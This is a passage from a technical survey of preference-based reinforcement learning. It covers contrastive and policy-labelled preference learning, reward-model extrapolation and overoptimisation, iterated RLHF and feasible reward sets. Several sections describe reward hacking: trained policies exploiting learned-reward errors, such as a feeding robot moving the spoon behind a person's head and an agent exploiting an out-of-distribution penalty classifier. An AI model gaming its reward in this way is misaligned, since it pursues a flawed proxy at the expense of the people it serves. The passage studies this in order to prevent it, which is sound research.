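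Adding any constant to both scores of a reward model fitted to the same choices would not change the fit, but it could lead an agent to walk back and forth forever. CPL's log-probabilities can't be shifted this way, because the probabilities of the actions in a state must add up to 1. Here, the only two log-probabilities with a gap of 2 are −0.13 and −2.13.

Hejna and colleagues proved that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited comparisons by a judge who follows the regret model. The proof requires comparisons between all possible segments of a given length, good or bad, and assumes that the algorithm knows the judge's discount factor.

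With limited data, many policies fit equally well. If a state has three actions and the data compare only the first two, which win equally often, then probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% fit as well as 10%, 10% and 80%. Hejna and colleagues therefore start from a policy that imitates all the segments, and multiply the rejected segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, raising the log-probabilities of both segments by the same amount lowers the loss, so the method favours actions that appear in the data, whether they won or lost. In this respect, CPL as used in practice relies on the data being reasonable.

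The CPL experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. For each task, a policy that succeeded about half the time produced the trajectories, and a simulated judge compared 64-step segments by estimated regret. With comparisons between all 2,500 segments, CPL's success rate averaged 67% over the six tasks. Imitating the preferred segments, which treats them as expert behaviour, averaged 51%, and imitating only the best tenth of the trajectories averaged 48%. The strongest competing method, P-IQL, which learns a reward and then trains a policy on the recorded data, averaged 56%.

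### The value of an action depends on who acts next

CPL's score for an action is the optimal advantage. Cho and colleagues propose a different score, which uses the policy $\pi$ that actually produced the segment:

$$\text{CPL:}\quad Q^{\pi^*}(s,a) - V^{\pi^*}(s) \qquad\qquad \text{Cho:}\quad Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi^*}(s).$$

Both compare the action with the best that an agent could do from state $s$. CPL values the action as if the agent behaved optimally afterwards, while Cho and colleagues value it by what $\pi$ would go on to achieve. (They call their score negative regret, but Knox and colleagues used "regret" for the sum of optimal advantages with the sign reversed.) They prove that the gap between the two is

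$$Q^{\pi^*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{l>0}\gamma^l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_l)\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side adds up how far $\pi$'s choices diverge from the optimal policy's in each state $\pi$ visits after the action. If $\pi$ is optimal from then on, the gap is zero.

Suppose a robot is three steps from the goal, receives a reward of −1 per step, and takes a step in the right direction. Ignoring the entropy bonus, CPL gives this step a score of 0. If the robot's policy will waste four steps later, the achieved value is −7 instead of −3, and Cho's score is −4.

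Cho and colleagues call the resulting error "likelihood mismatch" and illustrate it with an agent that can move to state $s_1$ or $s_2$. Data from a suboptimal policy make $s_2$ look better, because that policy scores +10 there, while data from the optimal policy make $s_1$ look better, with a score of +20. If each trajectory is labelled with the policy that produced it, these results are consistent, because $s_1$ is better for the optimal policy and $s_2$ for the suboptimal one. Without labels, an algorithm that assumes a single optimal policy has to attribute the conflicting results to chance in the environment.

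This can reverse the ranking of $s_1$ and $s_2$. Suppose the weak policy scores 0 through $s_1$, the optimal policy scores 20 through $s_1$ and 10 through $s_2$, and three quarters of the trajectories come from the weak policy. The average score is then 5 through $s_1$ and 10 through $s_2$. The algorithm treats the 20 as a chance outcome that occurs one time in four, so it ranks $s_2$ higher, even though an optimal agent would score 20 from $s_1$ every time.

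This happens only if the judge's choices depend on how well the acting policy finished. CPL's judge scores a move by what an optimal agent could do next, and so prefers the move to $s_1$ whoever made it. CPL therefore assumes that the judge ignores the later mistakes of whoever was acting. It doesn't assume that experts produced the data, although Cho and colleagues' description suggests it does. Whether the objection matters depends on whether real judges ignore those mistakes.

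There is some evidence that people don't judge every trajectory as if it came from the optimal policy. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of clips of a self-driving car, one faster and one more cautious. People who had first watched the car crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had watched it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no introductory video.

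The judges in that study considered what the car would do after training, whereas Cho's labels record which policy produced the clip. Dandekar and colleagues argue that judges should consider the trained agent. They used CPL to train agents on a small grid with cliffs, where each agent made random moves at a fixed rate. In three of four cases, the agent did best when the simulated judge assumed the correct rate. With half the moves random, the average return was −7.4 when the judge assumed this rate and −8.5 when it assumed a perfect agent, whose best route runs close to the cliffs. They also say that the judge should assume optimal behaviour, as CPL does, if noiseless comparisons are unlimited and the agent can carry out any policy.

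### Labelling each segment with its policy

Cho and colleagues' remedy, policy-labelled preference learning (PPL), stores the policy behind each segment alongside the preference. Their theorem turns the new score into

$$\alpha\Big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) - \bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta; s,a)\Big],$$

where $\bar D$ is the sum of later divergences, with the policy in training in place of the optimal one. Training still raises the probability of preferred actions and lowers that of rejected ones. It also moves the policy towards the one behind the preferred segment, and away from the one behind the rejected segment, in the states that follow.

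Part of this is the expert assumption again, because moving towards the preferred segment's policy helps only if that policy is good. Cho and colleagues state that PPL is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy if all the policies that generated the preferred segments are optimal, but that this rarely holds in practice. CPL's guarantee doesn't require those policies to be optimal.

The exact score also counts later mistakes many times. If the clumsy robot walks eight steps straight towards the goal before wasting four, each of those eight steps loses 4 points, so together they lose 32 points for a 4-point detour. It is hard to see why a judge would count it that way. In practice, Cho and colleagues use the segment itself as a sample of later behaviour and average the divergence over the next $L$ steps, which keeps the extra term small. With $L = 0$, PPL is the same as CPL.

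They compared the methods on the same six MetaWorld tasks, first on Hejna's data and then on new data of two kinds. The homogeneous data came from a policy that succeeded about half the time, and the heterogeneous data added trajectories from one that succeeded 20% of the time. "Dense" means that the judge compared every pair of segments, and "sparse" means one comparison for every two segments. These are average success rates over the six tasks, in per cent:

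| Data | Imitating preferred segments | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hejna's, dense | 51 | 56 | 64 | 65 |
| Hejna's, sparse | 51 | 63 | 62 | 63 |
| Homogeneous, dense | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
| Homogeneous, sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
| Heterogeneous, dense | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Heterogeneous, sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

(The imitation and P-IQL figures in the first two rows are from Hejna and colleagues' runs. The CPL figures there are Cho and colleagues' reruns, which came out slightly below the original 67% and 68%.)

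On Hejna's data, PPL did no better than CPL. On the new data, it beat CPL by 17 to 26 points, and the lead was larger when the data came from two policies. This fits the theory, but most of the lead remained when all the trajectories came from a single policy and there was no conflict between policies for labels to resolve. P-IQL, which doesn't use labels, also beat CPL on all four new data sets, by 12 to 18 points.

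Something else about the new data must have hurt CPL, which did worse than plain imitation on all four. Cho and colleagues say they kept the parts of each trajectory after the task had succeeded, which Hejna's code removes. They also didn't retrain the judge's critic, the learned value function that estimates regret, on the new trajectories, so the labels may be noisier. The critic came from a policy that always succeeded, so apart from its errors, it scored segments as CPL assumes. The experiment therefore doesn't test a judge who is influenced by the acting policy's later mistakes, the case where PPL should help most.

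PPL's results also varied between tasks. It had the highest success rate in 14 of the 24 combinations of task and new data set. PPL gained most over CPL in Bin Picking with sparse heterogeneous data, where it succeeded 84% of the time and CPL 18%. In Door Open, P-IQL beat PPL on all four new data sets. Cho and colleagues report that PPL earned the highest return in that task despite its modest success rate, so the task's reward can probably be exploited. In Plate Slide with homogeneous data, PPL was about a point behind CPL.

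### Missing and wrong labels

An algorithm that collects its own trajectories can record which policy produced each one. Cho and colleagues tested PPL in this setting too, training it from scratch on five tasks. It did about as well as PEBBLE, an established reward-learning method, with 9% as many parameters. Recorded data sets often lack this information, so for them Cho and colleagues assume that each segment came from a policy that always takes the recorded actions. This assumption lowered performance only slightly with homogeneous data, but substantially with heterogeneous data.

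The formula may explain why labels matter so little in the first case. In the practical version of PPL, the labelled policies' probabilities don't depend on the policy being trained, so a label only adds a fixed number to the score gap for that pair. This changes how strongly training responds to the pair, but not which actions it favours. Without labels, PPL is CPL with extra weight on later actions. The first action in a segment counts once, and actions more than $L$ steps in count twice. If PPL without labels keeps most of the gain, much of the gain probably comes from the weighting and not from knowing which policy acted.

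Wrong labels could do more harm in the exact version. If an expert's preferred segment is labelled as coming from a weak policy, the divergence term pulls the learner towards that policy. If every segment is labelled as coming from the learner's own policy, the term disappears and the result is CPL. Cho and colleagues didn't test deliberately wrong labels.

Other researchers have continued without labels. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL and still treats negative regret as the sum of optimal advantages. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) took Hejna's MetaWorld trajectories, generated preferences from the true reward, and fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward.

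### One response or many steps

The objection does not apply when a language model's task ends after one response to a prompt. With no later actions, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is just the reward of the response, whichever model wrote it, so the two scores are identical. Hejna and colleagues show that in this case CPL with a reference policy reduces to DPO.

Members of the same team later applied their idea to language models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* acknowledges that chance cannot be mistaken for a bad policy when the next state is just the old text plus the new text. It still keeps the divergence term, arguing that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue.

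For chat, RePO was trained on preference pairs from four different models. On AlpacaEval, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached a length-corrected win rate of 36.6% with RePO and 23.9% with DPO. Without policy labels, RePO reached 35.0%, so most of the gain over DPO didn't depend on knowing which model wrote each answer. KTO, which doesn't use these labels either, reached 34.7%. The labels helped more on a 4-billion-parameter model, where RePO reached 55.1% with them and 51.7% without them.

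For the mathematics test, a single model wrote all the training answers, and the labels made almost no difference on GSM8K (80.5% with them and 80.7% without). DPO reached 77.3%, but that comparison is weak because the researchers tuned only their own methods here, using a learning rate ten times that of the others.

RePO's lead over DPO may also come from the greater weight it gives to later actions. In the version without labels, each token's log-probability counts once for itself and again in the average for every earlier position. In a 300-token answer, the last token ends up with about seven times the weight of the first, and in a maths solution the final answer usually comes last. One experiment supports this explanation. The researchers added pairs in which the rejected answer was the preferred one with its last 16 to 80 tokens missing, so the pairs mainly taught the model to finish.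 This raised DPO's GSM8K accuracy by 5.2 points and left RePO's almost unchanged. They take this to mean that regret already includes a preference for complete answers.

The same objection applies, even in a deterministic environment, when the label on a step depends on later steps. A common way to label a step of mathematical reasoning is to let a model continue from it many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Suppose a weak model finishes correctly 10% of the time after an elegant first step and 40% of the time after a laborious one, while a strong model manages 90% and 60%. The weak model's labels then favour the laborious step, while the strong model's favour the elegant one. An algorithm that pools these labels without recording which model produced them has the same problem as Cho's learner with $s_1$ and $s_2$.

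This assumption is riskier for agents that work over many steps with tools. Search results, test runs and other people's replies vary by chance, and the recorded runs may come from several models of different strength. A run could fail because an early decision was bad, a tool returned something unhelpful, or a weak model made mistakes after a good start. Developers usually know which model produced each run, so they could easily keep that label.

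Knowing which policy acted still isn't enough to decide which step to prefer. If the model in training will never be strong enough to finish the elegant solution, the weak model's labels are better for training it, just as a clumsy agent is better off staying away from the cliffs.

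## What happens when a policy is trained on the learned reward?

Before training a policy on a learned reward, researchers usually hold out some comparisons and check how often the reward ranks the preferred trajectory first. These comparisons come from the same sampling policy as the training data, so the check covers only behaviour that this policy tends to produce. Training then pushes the new policy towards the trajectories that the reward scores highest, which the sampling policy may almost never have produced. If the preferred trajectories were expert behaviour, a good policy would stay close to them, and the data would support the reward's scores. But when they are only the better halves of poor pairs, good behaviour lies outside the data, where the scores are extrapolated and may be wrong.

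### A rare trajectory with a high score

In the earlier example, a weak policy produces trajectories A, B and C 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, with returns of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the policy also produces a disastrous trajectory D, with a return of −5, once in 10,000 attempts. A data set of 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of not containing D, in which case the reward model extrapolates D's score from the other three. Suppose the model scores A, B and C exactly right but gives D a score of 10, perhaps because D takes some feature of the better trajectories to an extreme.

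Held-out comparisons will barely reveal the mistake, because only one pair in 5,000 contains D. The average error over the sampling policy's trajectories is only 0.0015, and the correlation between the learned and true rewards is 0.98. But a policy that maximises the learned reward produces D every time and gets a true reward of −5, when it could have got 2 by producing A.

The difference between the best possible true return and the policy's own is the policy's regret, here 7. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) put the problem in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*: low training error does not guarantee low regret. A short calculation shows why. Write $\mu(\tau)$ for the sampling policy's probability of a trajectory, and let the average error be

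$$\epsilon = \sum_\tau \mu(\tau)\,\big|\hat R(\tau) - R(\tau)\big|.$$

The error on a single trajectory can be as large as $\epsilon/\mu(\tau)$, so however small $\epsilon$ is, a rare enough trajectory can have an error large enough to make the agent favour it.

Low error does guarantee low regret if it is small compared with the probability of the rarest trajectory. If every trajectory has probability at least $m$, the errors on any two add up to at most $\epsilon/m$. An agent that can choose any trajectory will pick a worse one over the best one only if the errors on the two add up to at least the difference in their returns, so its regret is at most $\epsilon/m$. In the example this bound is 15, and getting it below 1 would require an average error under 0.0001. Text has so many possible responses that $m$ is tiny and the guarantee has no practical value.

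With enough comparisons, D would eventually turn up in the data. More data doesn't help, though, if the reward model is too simple to match people's judgements everywhere. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that such a model settles for the best fit on the original policy's responses. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward parameters that fit best on pairs from the original policy, and $\theta^*$ those that fit best on pairs from a later policy $\pi^i$. On the later policy's pairs, the losses satisfy

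$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*),$$

and the two are typically equal only at the first training step. So even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited training, RLHF may not reach the best policy.

DPO has the same problem. Kim and colleagues show in their study of sampling quality that the DPO loss, like that of contrastive preference learning, doesn't constrain the probability of responses missing from the data.

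### What staying close to the reference policy changes

With RLHF's usual penalty, the best policy multiplies each trajectory's reference probability by $\exp(\hat R/\beta)$. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the errors that matter are then exponentially weighted ones. At $\beta = 1$, this weighting makes D count about 22,000 times as much as C. With the sampling policy as the reference, the results are:

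| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Probability of D | Average true return | Average true return with a correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | −5.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 99.98% | −5.0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 51% | −2.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The sampling policy averages 0.5, so training at $\beta = 1$ leaves the policy worse than it started. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as this outcome, in which optimising a reward that correlates with the true one under some base policy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. At $\beta = 2$ the penalty nearly eliminates D with little loss of return, but nobody could choose that value without knowing how wrong the reward was. Ackermann and colleagues used a default weight of 0.05, although reward scales differ between set-ups.

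For some kinds of error, no penalty weight is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the learned reward as the true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are more common than under an exponential distribution, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high learned reward while its true value stays at about the base policy's level. Suppose the base policy gives a certain response one time in a million, and that response gets a score of 10,000 by mistake. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises the average learned reward by 100. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.08. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, the best penalised policy improves on the base policy, and the paper proves that the improvement can be arbitrarily large.

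These calculations describe the best policy for a given reward, which a real training run may never reach. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient, the usual way of training language models on a reward. They proved, for a simple class of policies, that reward errors on outputs the starting policy rarely produces have a negligible effect over a limited training time. An output influences training in proportion to its probability, so D would have almost no influence at first. But the longer the training, the rarer the output has to be for this to hold, and the probability limit shrinks exponentially with training time. The result is less reassuring about habits that appear in answers to every prompt, such as the bold headings that multiplied in Geng and colleagues' experiment, because a policy in training will produce some of those in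 every batch.

The same analysis found that a policy can stall even when the reward is correct. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the mediocre output is much more common at the start. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre output and can take arbitrarily long to move away from it. The preferred output in a poor pair is often a mediocre one of this kind.

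### Accurate rewards and failed robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested learned rewards under favourable conditions. In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The researchers made a fully trained policy act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, then compared all 52,326 pairs from 324 of its runs, using the true reward to judge each pair without error. They trained a neural network on these comparisons to predict reward, then trained new policies on the learned reward for a million steps.

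| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failing policy scored higher on the learned reward than the successful policy did. The training algorithm had therefore optimized the reward as intended, and the failures came from the reward itself.

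In the feeding task, most runs approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions predicted the preferences about as well as the actual distance did. The learned reward kept rising as that difference fell, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, high speed was correlated with slightly higher reward in the data, and the arm learned to fold up and spin far faster than it had in any comparison. Removing the inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, largely solved the reaching problem. It didn't help with feeding, because the position of the spoon does matter there.

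Some of the preferred runs came from the fully trained policy, so they were expert behaviour. But hardly any runs showed a spoon behind the head, and the comparisons gave the model little evidence that this was bad. Expert data was therefore not enough to keep the reward accurate where it matters, because a learned reward also needs evidence about the bad behaviour that a policy could drift into.

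Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between learned and true rewards, using a metric that is 0 when the two are equivalent. A larger reward model was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the states in the training data (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited (0.71 against 0.60). Adding a penalty for leaving the training data made performance worse. The penalty came from a classifier trained to recognise the training data, and the policy apparently learned to exploit the classifier too.

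A learned reward can also look good because the policy that trained alongside it performs well. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested for this by freezing the finished reward and training a new agent on it from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the original agent learned over 50 rounds from 2,000 comparisons between clips of its own behaviour. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds, for up to 8 million steps in total. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

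When the original agent trained for longer, it ran better but the new agents did worse. With 8 million steps, nearly all the compared clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million they covered the whole range from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward had overfitted to good running and gave an untrained agent little guidance. So the preferred clips most like expert behaviour produced the reward that was least useful for training new agents. The trend did not appear in a small grid world, and HalfCheetah has a very simple true reward, so it is unclear how far the finding extends.

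Another grid world showed the D problem directly. An agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms and rarely entered the other, so the data contained little about that second room. The learned reward sometimes gave squares in it very high scores, and many new agents went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five separately trained reward models removed these failures because the models rarely made the same mistake on the same square. The original agents did equally well with one model or five, so their scores would not have revealed the problem.

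### Current reward models

Judging accuracy is still a poor guide to which reward will train the best policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and others chose at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But when the judges' preferences were used to train story-writing models, the judges that chose at once produced better writers in seven of eight matched settings. With 4 billion parameters for both judge and writer, the writer trained with the reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and fell to 501 by the end, while the writer trained with the other judge peaked at 961.

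The ratings came from a 32-billion-parameter judge that also chose without reasoning, and it may share some preferences with the judges that did well. A small follow-up with a different judge providing the ratings was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself was the problem.

Shang and colleagues found a weak link between accuracy and usefulness across a wider range of models. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as the ground truth, and compared each reward model's ranking accuracy with how much it had improved the language model. They also tried a modified accuracy score that ignored errors on responses too poor for the policy to favour. This usually predicted improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

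A learned reward can stay close to the truth while a policy trains on it. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language-model judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and Qwen3-1.7B trained on that estimate for 100 steps. Over the 25,600 answers the model produced during training, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, so the model never gained by fooling the judge. But the run was short, and the answers could be checked against an answer key. A reward's accuracy is much harder to check when it measures something like the quality of a story.

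### Comparing the new policy's own behaviour

A natural fix is to show judges trajectories from the new policy. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the trained policy produces D about half the time. If it generates new pairs, about half of them compare D with another trajectory, and D loses more than 99% of those. One round of these comparisons is enough to correct D's score. But the next policy may produce another trajectory that the learned reward scores too highly and no judge has seen.

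Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this cycle four times with small language models. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a much larger "gold" reward model picked the better answer to each, and a new reward model was trained on the results. The gap between learned and gold scores narrowed over the rounds, but the gains diminished after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Policies that moved far from the starting model ended up with negative gold scores in the first round, but by the fourth, policies that moved equally far kept positive scores.

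Reward models worked best when trained on the comparisons from all rounds rather than only the newest ones. Part of the advantage comes from having more data, but old comparisons also keep giving the reward model examples of bad behaviour. Policies that restarted from the original model in each round did best, while those that continued from an over-optimised predecessor didn't recover.

Tien and colleagues had less success with their robots. In each of 50 rounds, they compared ten runs from the latest policy with one another and with the original data. The robots still failed, although held-out accuracy stayed high. McKinney and colleagues' original agents also learned from fresh comparisons throughout training, and they performed well. The learned rewards still failed when used to train new agents, so the comparisons had corrected mistakes that the original agent encountered but left others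 in place.

Fresh pairs also need accurate labels. Raychev and colleagues drew new pairs from the current policy throughout training but labelled them all with the same unchanging judge, so the policy was trained on any mistakes the judge made about the new stories.

Ackermann and colleagues looked for a repair that needs no new judgements. They retrain the reward on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the new policy would be more likely to produce:

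$$w = \frac{\pi^i(\tau^+)\,\pi^i(\tau^-)}{\pi^1(\tau^+)\,\pi^1(\tau^-)},$$

where $\pi^1$ is the original policy and $\pi^i$ the current one. They also move the penalty's reference point to the latest policy after each retraining. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries was 73.6% after three such stages, compared with 62.9% for standard RLHF.

The reweighting may account for little of this. Because the raw weights vary greatly, Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power of 0.001, so a pair a million times as likely under the new policy counts at most 1.4% more. In a separate test with a single run per method, standard training reached 59.6%, moving the reference point alone 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%.

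## How can a reward be learned without assuming an expert?

Reweighting old pairs changes how much each comparison counts, but each pair still shows only which of two trajectories a judge preferred. An algorithm can also use information that the pairs leave out: how far each data source falls short of the best, how reliable each source is, what an expert did in a few cases, or whether either trajectory was acceptable. Someone has to supply this information, and it can be wrong.

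### Declaring how far short each source falls

The work by Kim and colleagues on inverse reinforcement learning without an optimal demonstrator starts from several sources of behaviour, all possibly poor. For each source $k$, someone declares an upper bound $\epsilon_k$ on its suboptimality gap (its shortfall from the best achievable return). The algorithm then keeps every reward under which no source does worse than declared. Write $d_k$ for how often source $k$ takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The set of surviving rewards, called the feasible reward set, is

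$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}) = \{\, r : \mathrm{SubOpt}(r, d_k) \le \epsilon_k \ \text{for every source } k \,\}, \qquad \mathrm{SubOpt}(r,d) = \max_{d'} r^\top d' - r^\top d.$$

The conditions are linear, so standard optimisation software can handle them in small environments. Kim and colleagues also fix the scale of the reward, because otherwise shrinking all rewards towards zero would satisfy any declaration.

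The rug example shows how bad behaviour can be informative. Suppose the algorithm is given that reaching the goal is worth 5 and has to learn the reward $x$ for each square of rug, whose true value is −1. Its data come from two robots, one that always walks straight across four squares of rug and one that never moves. Someone also specifies that the first robot's total reward is at most 4 below the best possible, and the second's at most 5 below.

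- If $x$ were below −1, the march would be more than 4 short, so $x$ is at least −1.
- If $x$ were positive, the march would earn more than 5 and leave the motionless robot more than 5 short, so $x$ is at most 0.

Under every remaining reward, no route is better than walking around the rug, although neither source ever took that route. The declarations contributed a great deal to this result. Declaring that a robot with a return of 0 is at most 5 short of the best possible return means declaring that no behaviour earns more than 5.

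#### Two guarantees

Kim and colleagues measure success by how suboptimal the truly optimal policy could look under the worst reward left in the set. Both of their guarantees require that the declarations do not rule out the true reward. The simpler one is

$$\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})} \mathrm{SubOpt}(r, d^*) \;\le\; \min_{(d,\epsilon)} \big\{ \lVert d - d^*\rVert_1 + \epsilon \big\},$$

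where $d^*$ is the optimal policy's behaviour and the minimum covers every mixture $d$ of the sources, with their declared levels averaged in the same proportions. This bound is small only if some mixture behaves almost optimally and has a small declared gap, so it mostly covers data that is already close to expert.

The other guarantee needs no near-optimal source. Take any wrong reward $\tilde r$ that makes the optimal policy look more than $\delta$ short. The theorem requires a source $k$ and a reward $r'$, under which the optimal policy really is optimal, such that

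$$(\tilde r - r')^\top (d^* - d_k) > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon_k - \delta \le \mathrm{SubOpt}(r', d_k) \le \epsilon_k.$$

The source's gap under $\tilde r$ is the sum of three parts: the optimal policy's gap (more than $\delta$), the first expression above (more than 0), and the source's gap under $r'$ (at least $\epsilon_k - \delta$). The total exceeds $\epsilon_k$, so the algorithm discards $\tilde r$. If such a source exists for every bad reward, the optimal policy's gap is at most $\delta$ under any reward the algorithm keeps. Sources can be very poor, but the declarations must be accurate to within $\delta$ for the sources that rule out bad rewards.

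#### Counterexamples to the older methods

Kim and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy and ranking methods can still have a large error on data that makes the first bound arbitrarily small. Their maximum-entropy example has one state and two actions. One good source nearly always takes the better action, and many bad sources always take the worse one. The method weights each source by a reliability coefficient based on its declared level. Because these coefficients are all positive, enough bad sources outweigh the good one. For example, if the good source has a coefficient of 5 and is right 90% of the time, nine bad sources with a coefficient of 0.5 each are enough to reverse the learned order of the actions. The bad sources don't affect the feasible set, because declaring that a source may be as bad as possible imposes no condition.

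The counterexample for ranking is less convincing. It has a good source, two middling ones and a bad one, and the only comparisons are that each of the first three beats the bad one. When rewards must add up to 1, the ranking method gives all of the reward to the middling action. But the good source is optimal and declared to be so, and the ranking method isn't given this information. Adding one comparison in which the good source beats a middling one is enough to give the good action the highest reward.

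The experiments clearly favour the feasible set. In a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts or traps, each source knew how to use only one portal and ignored the others. Under the reward learned by the feasible-set method, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 on average with one source and by 0.043 with 20. With the maximum-entropy method, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. When the sources instead knew more portals, up to all 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.428 to 0.002 for the feasible set and from 0.594 to 0.330 for maximum entropy.

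A language-model test used arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to calculation tools. Each of five sources could use only one tool and wrote a dummy call for the others, a regular pattern of failure that is rare in real sources. The feasible-set method scored the correct sequence of calls above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one source and 75% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected from a constant reward, because dummy calls were more common than correct ones.

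#### When the declared levels are wrong

Changing the declarations in the rug example gives different sets of rewards:

| March declared at most | Motionless robot declared at most | Rewards per square of rug that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 short (true) | 5 short (true) | −1 to 0 |
| 6 short | 7 short | −1.5 to 0.5 |
| 2 short | 5 short | −0.5 to 0 |
| 0 short | 5 short | 0 only |
| 4 short | 4 short | none |

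Loose declarations keep the true reward but also admit rewards that favour stepping on the rug. Tight declarations can exclude the true reward. This is sometimes harmless, as in the third row, where walking around the rug is still the best route. Declaring the march to be 0 short treats it as expert behaviour, and leaves only a reward that ignores the rug. In the last row no reward fits, so we can at least tell that a declaration is wrong.

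When nobody knows the levels, Kim and colleagues propose starting with loose values and tightening them gradually while checking performance on held-out data. Their grid-world experiment suggests rough values can be good enough. They used 0.1 for every source, even when the sources ranged from knowing one portal to knowing all of them.

Preference data could enter this scheme as two sources, the winners and the losers. In the A, B, C example, the best trajectory earns 2, while the winners average 0.69 and the losers 0.31, so they fall short by 1.31 and 1.69. Preference labels don't reveal these shortfalls, but they do support an optional condition that Kim and colleagues allow, that one source must earn at least a certain amount more than another.

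Such a condition is useful because a constant reward satisfies every declared level. To choose among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues take the one that most separates the sources from a policy known to be worse, such as a language model before fine-tuning. They also suggest penalising actions that no source took. This would penalise the best behaviour if that behaviour is missing from the data, as the walk around the rug is.

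### Estimating how reliable each source is

Instead of asking for declared levels, an algorithm can estimate them. Kim and colleagues describe a family of methods in which all sources share one reward and each has its own reliability coefficient. For comparisons, this changes the Bradley–Terry model to

$$P_k(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \sigma\big(\beta_k\,[R(\tau^1) - R(\tau^2)]\big),$$

where $\beta_k$ is the reliability of judge $k$. If one judge prefers the walk around the rug to the clipped corner 73% of the time and another does so 62% of the time, the second judge's coefficient is about half the first's. A careful judge's labels then have more influence on the reward than a careless judge's.

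The probabilities depend only on the product of $\beta_k$ and the reward. Doubling every reward and halving every coefficient gives the same predictions, so the comparisons show how reliable judges are relative to one another, but not how large the rewards are. Algorithms usually fix one coefficient, or the average, at 1. This choice affects later policy training, because doubling the reward has the same effect on the trained policy as halving the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

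Judges also need to have compared some of the same pairs. If one judge compares only A with B and another only A with C, we can't tell from the data whether the first judge is careless or A and B are nearly equal.

Estimating reliability can also lead the algorithm to trust the wrong sources. In the example with one good source and nine bad ones, the likelihood is highest when the nine are modelled as perfectly reliable and the good one as random. The algorithm treats agreement as evidence of reliability, which works when sources make independent mistakes but fails when most of them make the same ones. Several language models from one family could easily make the same mistakes.

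The same ambiguity of scale arises if the noise belongs to the response instead of the judge. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which each response has an average quality $r$ and a spread $s$, so that people can agree about one response and disagree about another. The probability of preferring response 1 is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

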